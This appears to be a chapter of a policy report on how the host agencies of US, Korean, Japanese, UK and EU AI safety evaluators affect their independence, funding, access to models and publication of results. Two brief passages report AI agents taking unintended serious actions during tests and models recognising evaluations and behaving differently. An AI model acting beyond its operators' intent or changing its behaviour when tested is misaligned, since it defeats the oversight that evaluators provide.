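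By early November there was little sign of these benefits. The centre's allocation was still $10 million and it had no permanent head. In October, Trump also made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating AI policy, so the centre's staff may have one more office to satisfy. The centre has clearly lost some control over its own work, but its gain in influence is still mostly hoped for. More money, and a published finding that embarrassed a favoured American developer, would support the optimistic view.

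### The House bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in statute for the first time. The table describes the bill as drafted for introduction.

| Subject | Provision | Likely effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Stays in NIST. The Secretary "may" study moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there | Little change; the study is optional |
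| Mandate | Measure risks and ensure continued US leadership in AI | Keeps testing and promotion together |
| Director | The Secretary appoints someone qualified | No fixed term and no limit on dismissal |
| Testing | Voluntary agreements; no regulatory or enforcement powers | Developers can still refuse access |
| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations | Gives the choice to the director, but no duty to publish |
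| Company information | No release without the company's consent, and no government may use it to regulate the company's related activities | Encourages cooperation but could keep flaws secret |
| Access to the White House | The director joins interagency talks on AI and may send assessments directly to two White House bodies | A formal way around the host |
| Staff | Up to 15 experts on higher pay | Helps the centre compete with AI companies |
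| Money | Authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Congress must still provide the money each year |
| Duration | Ends five years after enactment | Leaves the centre's future open |

The bill would do more to secure the centre's existence than its independence. A president would need Congress's agreement to abolish it, at least until the law expired, but the Commerce Secretary could still dismiss a director who insisted on publishing. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board's law limits the removal of members and requires the Transportation Secretary to respond to its recommendations in writing.

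The clause on company information might have the largest effect on what the public learns. An evaluator's conclusions about an unreleased model often depend on details that only its developer can supply. If the developer refused consent, the centre might have to leave out the evidence that makes a finding convincing. The centre would need no such permission for Chinese models with public weights, so the law could make the existing imbalance in its reports permanent.

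The same clause would bar governments from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. It might have prevented the Commerce Department from basing export controls on the centre's own tests, though it would not have stopped the department from acting on Amazon's warning. The clause might make developers more open with evaluators, but a government could also discover a serious danger through its own evaluator and be unable to use the evidence.

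Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with supporters from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 a week later. Members amended the bill to add work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, listed no action after the committee's vote as of mid-November. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

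A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and let it license the private organisations that audit AI models. It would also authorise $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Most Democrats opposed the draft because it would override many state AI laws. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth.

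### NIST's part in these events

NIST probably did not cause the centre's loss of independence. The White House reportedly decided to remove Burns, stop the reports and move staff, and Lutnick signed the export controls. None of the accounts describes NIST's managers asking for any of this.

NIST's face recognition programme has the same host and parent department as the centre. It kept publishing results broken down by developer in 2026, while the centre reportedly had to pause its reports, so the host alone cannot explain the difference. Advanced AI models matter far more to the White House than face recognition software does, and a report on their abilities is more likely to help an attacker.

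The Commerce Department is more responsible than NIST. Lutnick gave the centre its promotional duties and, if The Information's source is right, invited the White House to help run it. A host department that valued the centre's independence could at least have made it harder for the White House to gain such control.

Some evidence suggests that NIST softened the effects. The centre kept experienced researchers and continued to publish technical guidance, and Raman's appointment put a scientist from the host agency, not a political adviser, formally in charge. But the White House had little reason to stop the work that continued. Showing that NIST was protecting the centre would require a report that NIST published despite White House opposition.

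The evidence suggests that NIST failed to prevent these events because it had no means to. Another host might have done no better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the legal protections that the centre lacks, and Trump still dismissed one of its commissioners. A statute would probably have helped by making interference slower and more visible, but it would not have guaranteed the centre's independence.

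The centre also lacked allies like the armed forces, which had helped save NIST's director in the AD-X2 affair because they needed his scientists. In 2026 the administration gave security agencies their own testing process, so those agencies had less reason to defend the centre.

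## The Korean and Japanese institutes inside industrial technology agencies

The South Korean and Japanese institutes sit inside industrial technology agencies, which promote industry more openly than a standards agency such as NIST does. They are therefore a more direct test of whether a mandate to promote industry weakens an evaluator.

### An evaluator beside ETRI's AI laboratories

ETRI is a state research institute for electronics and telecoms that answers to South Korea's science ministry. It lists the AI Safety Institute among its departments, along with two AI research laboratories and a Technology Commercialization Division. Under the accreditation rules for inspection bodies, the AI Safety Institute would probably be Type C, which the rules allow if the body keeps inspection separate from design work.

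The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a district south of Seoul with many technology companies. Its host, ETRI, has its main campus more than 100 kilometres away in Daejeon. If Kwak is right that officials absorb the outlook of the people around them, the companies in Pangyo may influence the evaluators more than ETRI's engineers do.

At the opening, director Kim Myung-joo promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily. He also said the institute would make sure Korean AI companies met no obstacles when expanding abroad. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and other institutions formed a consortium around the institute, and Kim said it would share solutions so that safety rules did not hold companies back.

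Kim was right that the institute is not a regulator, and a new evaluator that needs companies' cooperation has good reason to reassure them. But he was also telling his staff that success included exports. This goal could encourage rigour as well as leniency. Kim wants foreign governments to accept Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat the tests in each country, and those governments are unlikely to accept results from an institute known for leniency.

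The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* page also lists a safety consulting service among its core duties. If the institute advises a developer and later tests the developer's model, the evaluators may have to judge their own advice. Requiring different people to do the two jobs would reduce this conflict, but a very small staff would find that rule hard to follow.

### Six technical evaluators

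Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (September 2026) reported that only six people at the Korean institute carried out technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. It also reported that the institute had far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

The staff comparison probably understates the Korean institute's relative size. The British figure covers all employees, only about half of them technical, and the American figure also looks like a total. If only technical staff are counted, the British institute is still perhaps 17 times as large as the Korean one, down from 33 times.

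ETRI employs many engineers but has not solved the institute's staff shortage. It lent the institute eight people at the start, and the plan was to reach about 30. Asia Business Daily linked the shortage to the institute's position inside ETRI, and said that British evaluators reportedly earned as much as 200 million won a year, which made it easier for Britain to recruit talented people. A host can therefore weaken an evaluator through ordinary limits on pay and recruitment, even if no one tries to influence a test.

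Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the ruling Democratic Party, brought up the six evaluators again at a parliamentary audit of research institutes in October, according to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*. He argued that promoting AI and making it safe were equally important.

For 2027 the science ministry proposed 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024. Safety spending would rise by 36 per cent in 2027, but spending on performance and infrastructure would rise by 116 per cent. These growth rates imply a ratio of about 141 to 1 in 2026.

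The ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety, because more than half of the larger sum would buy servers for AI computing, and the cost of testing a model does not rise in proportion to a country's servers. But the 27.4 billion won also has to cover work on deepfakes, ethics and the social effects of AI, so the institute can receive only part of it. After criticism in parliament, the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December 2026, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

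### Article 12 of the AI Basic Act

Unlike the American and British bodies, the Korean institute has a basis in statute. Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an AI safety institute that analyses safety risks and works with others on them, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The institute already existed when parliament passed the Act in December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

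The statute protects the institute's existence more than its independence. If the Stimson Center's summary is accurate, the minister can choose the institute's host, so a future minister could move it out of ETRI without asking parliament. The minister also funds the industry. The Act's stated purpose includes both protecting human rights and "strengthening national competitiveness", according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

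The Act's rule on recusal (standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest) seems to apply to members of the President's AI strategy council and not to the institute's evaluators. In the list of articles published by KLRI (2026), the Korean government's legal research institute, the rule comes between the articles on the council and the one on expert committees.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by an American technology policy think tank, proposed amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use and to publish the results. The institute has tested many released models without such an amendment, so authority to publish would probably have made more difference than authority to test. A legal duty to publish would have been stronger still, since an evaluator that only has permission can be persuaded not to.

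### Safety tests in the national model project

The science ministry is also running a competition to develop Korean foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies can build products on. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-ups Upstage and Motif Technologies reached the second round in August 2026, and the ministry planned to eliminate one of the four.

Kim said in November 2026 that his institute had carried out the project's safety evaluation, but safety had no separate place in the published scoring for the second round. As 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, the 100 points consisted of:

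- 25 points for a set of capability tests by the private firm Artificial Analysis;
- 15 points for tests by a Korean government agency;
- 35 points from expert reviewers;
- 25 points from users.

The experts may have considered safety when awarding their 35 points. 유 (2026), in *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'*, reported before the round that observers expected more weight on industrial use and commercial potential. A team that moved engineers from capability work to safety would therefore have risked losing points it could count on, for safety improvements the judges might not have noticed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks describes this problem, except that here the ministry's scoring affected the developers as well as the evaluator.

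The models' scores on the Artificial Analysis tests were public. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, even though LG had led the first round's capability tests. The ministry was evidently willing to let an outside firm's capability tests embarrass one of the country's largest companies. None of these accounts gives comparable safety scores.

ETRI itself may have had a stake in the competition. Accounts of the second round name the four competitors but not all of their partners, so they do not show whether ETRI worked with one of them or with an earlier competitor. If it did, the institute was examining a product that its own host had helped develop, and a good result would have reflected well on ETRI. None of these accounts describes a rule that would have required the institute to withdraw from that test. There is also no evidence that it treated any model more leniently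 than the others.

ETRI could avoid its own conflict of interest by not joining any team in the competition, but the science ministry above it would still have one. The ministry chose the teams, paid for the project and would have to explain a serious flaw in a model it had supported. Only a host outside the ministry could remove that conflict.

The project also shows how a ministry that promotes the industry can help an evaluator. A government that gives developers money and computing power can require safety testing in return. The institute evaluated the national models, but it still has to ask most foreign developers for access. The British government had similar power over Huawei. For the full benefit, the ministry would have to publish the safety results and count them in the scoring.

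### Test results kept from the public

The Korean institute withheld most of its findings for its first year and a half. The main exception was its evaluation of Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which it carried out with an industry standards association. In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list included the names of the models and the types of test but no results, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, an article on the technology news site ZDNet Korea.

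Unnamed industry observers cited by ZDNet Korea thought the institute was uncomfortable revealing how far Korean models, including those in the national project, lagged those of large foreign companies. If they were right, this would be a clear case of a promotional mandate affecting publication. The institute also withheld the foreign models' results, which it would have had to do to hide the gap.

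Other plausible explanations are that the institute had promised developers confidentiality, feared losing access to their models, or doubted its own measurements. Six evaluators working on nothing else for all 16 months would have had only about 2.3 person-months for each model, and a cautious scientist might not want to publish a ranking based on so little work. The capability scores published in August also count somewhat against the observers' explanation, because the ministry had commissioned tests that exposed Korean models to comparison with foreign ones. But officials may be more willing to admit that a model is weak than that it is dangerous.

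In June 2026, the institute changed its policy. It published detailed results of joint tests with Singapore, replacing the models' names with letters, and Kim said it would disclose almost everything in future unless the company concerned refused. The change is an improvement, but letting companies refuse could make the published results misleading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the institute tests 40 models and finds serious flaws in 10. Companies let it publish 27 of the 30 good results but only 3 of the 10 bad ones. The public would see serious flaws in 3 of 30 models, or 10 per cent, when the share among all tested models was 25 per cent. This would happen even though every published result was accurate and the institute had softened no findings. The institute could reduce the problem by continuing to list every model it tests and marking those whose developers refused publication,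 so that readers could treat a refusal as a possible warning.

### Access through diplomacy and law

Kim has been frank about how little power the institute has. In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, he said that companies do not give evaluators access simply because the evaluators want to test something. He argued that the institute must improve its testing and also secure access through diplomacy and law. He added that the institute only supplies evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions.

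Kim's interview suggests that his emphasis has changed since 2024. He still did not want to regulate companies and said that tests should not become another burden on them, but he no longer relied on cooperation alone to get access before release.

The diplomatic route has produced agreements with three leading developers. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. The OpenAI agreement covers methods for testing high-risk uses and work with the institute's Korean-language test data. The Anthropic agreement includes attempts to make AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) behave dangerously. The agreements promise cooperation, but in November Kim still described access to models before release as an unsolved problem for the institute.

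A ministry that combines diplomacy with safety testing can use its relationship with a company to get its evaluators access, but it has more to lose if they publish something that offends the company. In April, ZDNet Korea also reported that Google planned to open an AI campus in South Korea and work with the government on a national research project. Japan's government was in the same position with Anthropic in October 2025.

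Kim also asked the government to build a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. Evaluators could run dangerous tests there without risking damage to other systems, and companies might use it because they could not easily afford their own. However, if companies ran their own tests there, the institute would have to make sure they did not withhold bad results.

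### Japan's institute inside IPA

Besides promoting technology, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) holds the national examinations for IT engineers and runs a scheme that certifies the security of IT products, so it has experience testing people and products against agreed standards. Its parent, the industry ministry METI, housed Japan's former nuclear safety agency. METI has less control over the AI institute than it had over that agency, because officials from many ministries and agencies, including those responsible for communications, defence and foreign affairs, jointly steer the institute.

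Shared control could protect evaluators from METI, since other ministries would notice if it tried to suppress a finding. It could also make awkward findings harder to publish. The rule for releasing a report matters more than the number of ministries involved. Suppose ten ministries each independently had a 95 per cent chance of approving an awkward report. If any one of them could block it, the chance of publication would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a majority could approve it, publication would be almost certain.

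The government eventually wants the institute to be nearly as large as the British one, but the 60 staff it plans for now would be less than a third of the British total. If the 60 include all 13 officials on loan from other ministries, those officials would make up more than a fifth of the staff. Officials from the defence ministry or the police could help design realistic tests of dangerous capabilities, but a team that replaces its borrowed staff every year or two will keep losing the experience that makes evaluators hard to fool.

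The government presents the institute as neutral, but the programme that funds it also aims to increase private investment in AI. Neutrality and that aim conflict when an evaluator finds a serious flaw in the product of a company that is deciding whether to invest in Japan. Investment is easier to count than prevented harm, so officials may judge the programme mainly by investment. Separate targets for testing, such as the number of models examined and reports published, would make this less likely.

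There is no documented case of Japan's institute softening or withholding an adverse finding about a model. This is only weak evidence of its independence, because as of April 2026 it was still preparing to test models and so had few findings to withhold.

### Technical help and promotional pressure

ETRI's best contribution to AI testing came from outside the safety institute. Its standards researchers led work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international specification for testing AI systems, which was completed in November 2025 after more than five years. The specification extends existing software testing methods to AI and covers training data quality, bias, inputs designed to fool a model, and the loss of accuracy that can occur after a model goes into use. ETRI is also editing a specification for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with a target date of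 December 2027.

This work shows that an industrial technology agency can have expertise in testing. It is weaker evidence that the host has improved the safety institute's evaluations, because ETRI began the work years before the institute existed, and none of these accounts describes the institute using the specification. A general testing standard also does not cover how to determine whether a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon.

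The same work also has a promotional purpose. ETRI presented the specification as support for the government's "Sovereign AI" strategy, which aims to let South Korea develop and control its own AI, and as proof that ETRI was now a leader in global competition. One of the two editors came from STA Testing Consulting, a software testing company that ETRI describes as one of its start-ups. Rules that require more testing could bring such companies more customers, so ETRI and the companies around it have a commercial reason to favour more testing, whereas the usual fear is that a promotional host will favour less. That incentive does not extend to making the tests strict.

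Kim wants private testing companies to take over some of the work, because no institute could be expert in everything from dangerous chemicals to teenage addiction. He said the institute should help these companies grow to a global level. A public institute that promotes private testers would need to check their work carefully, particularly if developers can choose and pay their own tester. In Gujarat, staff did this kind of checking by repeating pollution measurements.

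Local evaluators are useful whatever institution hosts them. Kim pointed out that the same model can behave more or less safely in Korean than in English, so South Korea cannot rely entirely on the larger British institute. The Korean institute also tests a wider range of risks than its size would suggest. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, described it testing recent Korean and foreign models for risks from cyberattacks, national security threats and agents acting on their own.

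This record only partly fits the prediction that evaluators in industrial technology agencies will produce guides and tools instead of running demanding tests. Japan's institute fits it well so far, but the Korean one tested 42 models with a tiny staff. The prediction about adverse findings has held up better, since neither institute is known to have published a seriously damaging result about a named domestic developer. In South Korea's case, the public cannot tell whether the models did well or the institute withheld the results.

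No published account describes anyone at ETRI, IPA or their ministries ordering an evaluator to change or soften a finding. The clearest documented problem is the Korean institute's long silence about its results, and the only evidence that promotional pressure caused it is the opinion of unnamed observers. Publishing full safety results, including unfavorable ones, for the models in the national project would be good evidence that the institute can be frank about products its ministry has funded.

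## The UK institute and the EU AI Office as separate offices inside government

The Korean and Japanese institutes belong to agencies that did other work long before AI testing began. Britain instead created a new office inside a ministry. The European Commission also created an office for AI, but gave it a law to enforce.

### From taskforce to institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. The taskforce published a progress report 81 days after its founding, according to CFG. By then it had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI laboratories, and it soon tripled that total. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

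The AI Security Institute says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government". It has its own directors, advisory board, budget and brand, and runs its own recruitment, but in law it was a directorate, or internal division, of the technology ministry, DSIT. Ministers gave it these freedoms and could take them back without asking Parliament.

The host department was no more secure. Kattel (2026) points out in *The Moving Ministry* that a British prime minister can easily move, rename or close a department, while the same change might take years in continental countries that fix their ministries in law. Burnham abolished DSIT, then barely three and a half years old, on his first day in office. The institute kept its name and moved to the Cabinet Office. In October the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as part of DSIT, which was probably an oversight but suggests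 that its public identity depended little on its department.

### Money and pay

In June 2026 the institute's website listed its funding as £66 million a year, slightly more than the £60 million in DSIT's spending plans. The institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The host clearly strengthens the evaluator here, because a small independent evaluator could not buy computing power on that scale.

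The institute may receive more money. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the Budget had put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing of advanced AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The institute will receive only part of that sum.

The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of an employee's base salary into a pension, which is almost £29,000 a year for someone earning £100,000. This narrows the pay gap with AI companies a little, but a pension matters less to a researcher who expects to return to industry in a few years.

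### Recruits and investors from the AI industry

Much of the institute's expertise comes from the companies it tests. Between them, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, once led OpenAI's governance team.

The best-documented conflict of interest is Hogarth's. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* shows that when he became chair he held shares in four companies within the taskforce's scope, one of which was Anthropic. He and the ministry's most senior official agreed on these measures:

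- He sold his shares in Anthropic and two of the others, at their value when he became chair, so that he could not profit from later events.
- He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in the fourth company, Stability AI.
- He stood aside from purchasing decisions that involved companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He agreed not to share confidential information from the institute with his outside businesses.

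Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. The rules allowed him to keep small passive holdings through investment funds.

These measures are stricter than disclosure alone, and fixing the sale price removed an obvious reason to favour Anthropic. Britain kept its chair by ending his financial tie to Anthropic, while the White House reportedly removed the head of the US centre because he had worked for the company. But the register covers only Hogarth's interests. A researcher's friendships at a former employer, or hopes of returning to it, are much harder to declare or remove. Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners suggests that such hopes can affect decisions without any explicit deal.

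Leung's case instead involves a conflict of duties. When she gave up her full-time posts, the minister for AI praised her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. According to the Cabinet Office, she then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She therefore still has a role in both testing and policy.

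### The change of name and scope in 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told MPs that the institute's work "does not centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias, and that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

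Kyle said these had always been the institute's priorities. If so, the announcement mostly described existing practice. But it also showed staff which proposals for new tests ministers would welcome, and Kyle didn't need a vote in Parliament to do this.

When the UK institute was renamed, it also gained a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute objected that advanced AI models carry significant risks when armed forces and security agencies use them, partly because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. Such a partnership gives evaluators secret knowledge they need to test for weapons risks, but it could also make them reluctant to report that a model is unsafe for military use.

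### A host that promotes and uses AI

DSIT wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and sell to British public services while its institute looked for flaws in their models. Both aims appear in the press release about the institute's new name, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked forward to exploring how the company's Claude models could help British government agencies and promised to keep working closely with the institute on evaluation (DSIT). The institute has also expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research agreement.

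A company that hopes for government contracts has a good reason to let government evaluators see its models. But ministers then have a reason to dislike a damaging report, since they would have to explain why the government was buying the product. There is no evidence that anyone at DSIT asked the institute to soften a finding for this reason.

The move to the Cabinet Office changed this conflict without ending it. The UK government transferred the institute there along with responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption in the public sector, including the civil service. The institute's host is therefore now a leading user of the kind of product the institute tests, which would count against Type A status under the accreditation rules for inspection bodies.

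The institute also remains linked to the business department through its minister. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, speaks for the institute in Parliament. In a September 2026 letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, whose purpose is economic growth.

### Access by consent

The institute's access to unreleased models has always depended on companies' consent. In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by a Politico report that the institute could not get some models before release, although developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to pre-release testing (Computer Weekly). By June 2026 it was one of the few organisations to have tested both Mythos and Fable early. The law had not changed in between, so any improvement must have come from skill, money and political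 support.

The Prime Minister's backing probably helps the institute. In late November 2026 Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about risks from AI, and his office asked companies to work with the institute on new standards. Few evaluators have a host whose head can speak directly to a developer's chief executive. But companies could refuse the request without breaking the law.

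The institute says that working closely with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. Developers get useful advice, and evaluators learn things they could not discover from outside. But as with the Korean institute's consulting service, evaluators may later have to judge their own advice.

### What the institute has published since the move

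Theories of capture predict that an office in central government will criticise companies freely but avoid embarrassing ministers. The best early evidence on this comes from an accident in the UK institute's tests.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute all reported cases in which AI agents took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then began to restrict internet access more tightly and monitor its tests in real time. Narayan said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. His statement implied that the institute's safeguards had been inadequate, even though its staff include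 the government's experts on AI control.

Publishing this counts somewhat against the prediction, because the findings embarrassed a government body weeks after it had moved closer to the Prime Minister. However, the incidents affected outside organisations, so staying silent would have been difficult. The institute also investigated itself, without an independent board like the one that investigates plane crashes in the United States.

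The November letter to Burnham is weaker evidence, since it supported a call for global action that he made the same day. He hopes to make an international agreement on AI safety a centrepiece of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the institute is to publish details of new standards for the G20 to discuss. Warnings from the institute about advanced AI now benefit its host, so it may face political pressure to raise alarm as well as to reassure. A finding that a new model was less dangerous than ministers had suggested would be a useful test of the institute's independence.

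### Parliament and a statutory footing

Outside critics have worried about both capture and weakness. In a report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee was concerned about AI policy as a whole and feared that a few companies could come to control the market. It also thought the government focused too much on a narrow view of safety, so it was not asking for a stronger institute.

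MPs have complained more often about the institute's lack of powers. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most advanced developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that DSIT planned a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn the government's institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

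The government then moved away from this plan. When an MP asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer in the Lords when asked about binding regulatory functions. In December, an MP regretted that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament and called for a stronger statutory remit for the institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

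Regulating a hospital's diagnostic software at the point of use is reasonable, because a health regulator can examine how the hospital uses it. Such regulation does not help evaluators examine a general model while it is still with its developer and not yet in use.

Narayan was still unpersuaded in the autumn of 2026. He said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already in effect banned "superintelligence", because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law prevented the training of large models. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese also quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law and that copyright owners generally enforce their rights by suing. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training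 in Britain would not give the institute access to the models it mostly tests, which companies train abroad.

The strongest parliamentary criticism came on 18 November 2026, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* praised the institute's expertise but found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It found that Britain lacks, among other things, legal powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to halt a release. The government usually has two months to respond to such a report, so no response was due before January 2027.

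The committee had also found the institute hard to question. In September its chair complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute then offered a date when MPs would be away (Business and Trade Committee (2026)). The institute gave evidence in October. Its move to the Cabinet Office had made oversight less clear, because the House of Commons appoints this committee to examine the business department.

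A statute could give the institute access to models, protect it from ministers, or both. The reported bill would have loosened ministers' control, whereas the committee's recommendation on access is about the institute's power over companies. With legal access but no protection from ministers, the institute would learn more, but the government could still decide what the public heard. CFG also thought that binding rules might weaken the institute's relations with companies, but that they might simply stop companies from breaking their promises.

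### The EU AI Office

The AI Office opened in May 2024 in the European Commission's digital directorate, DG Connect. Its original task was to implement the EU's AI Act, and the Commission added the duties of a safety institute later, when governments were forming their international network. Like the British institute, the AI Office has no legal identity of its own. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission.

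But the Act gives the Commission powers that no British minister has. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

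To check compliance, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

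The Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. This gives outsiders a way to prompt an evaluation that the Commission's own officials might prefer to avoid. However, the Commission chooses the panel's members and decides how to respond to an alert.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use those powers, particularly since a careful evaluation and a legal dispute about its results could each take longer.

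The AI Office was slow to fill its senior technical posts. CFG found that the office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days. CFG suggested that the AI Office might do better to focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution. This evidence dates from 2024, so it is a better guide to how hard it is to start such work inside an existing bureaucracy than to the AI Office's current technical ability.

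The AI Office's duty to promote innovation and the adoption of AI could conflict with its testing more sharply than a promotional mandate does elsewhere. Criticism of a model by the British institute may embarrass ministers, but a finding by the AI Office can lead to a fine, and the Commission may have to decide whether to remove a popular product from the European market.

### Technical skill and legal power

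The UK institute has more than three years of practice in evaluating models and good relations with developers, but it has no right to access their models. The EU AI Office has that right but has done much less testing.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. By this standard, the British institute can provide information about developers who cooperate, but it cannot make them answer for what it finds. The AI Act meets all three conditions on paper. Rost also notes that recent models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, a problem that even full access to their inner workings does not solve. The AI Office will therefore need evaluators skilled enough to notice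 when a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

Whether skilled evaluators who rely on voluntary access find more flaws than less skilled ones with legal powers depends partly on how many models companies volunteer. If, for illustration, British evaluators found 75 per cent of the serious flaws in each model they examined and the AI Office found 40 per cent, the British would find more in total as long as they saw more than 53 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.75) of the models open to the AI Office. Companies may be most reluctant to show the models that worry them most, in which case the British would need to see a larger share.

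The AI Office's weakness may be easier to correct than the UK institute's, because the Commission can hire outside experts under its existing powers, while the institute would need new legislation to gain a right of access. But a legal right of access could make companies more defensive, since they would be helping an evaluator build a case against them. Evidence that developers give the AI Office only what the law requires, while volunteering much more to the UK institute, would support this concern.

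### Separation, money or political support

The British institute's standing has at least three plausible causes: its position as a separate office, its funding and the support of prime ministers. CFG mentioned all three, along with the institute's early start.

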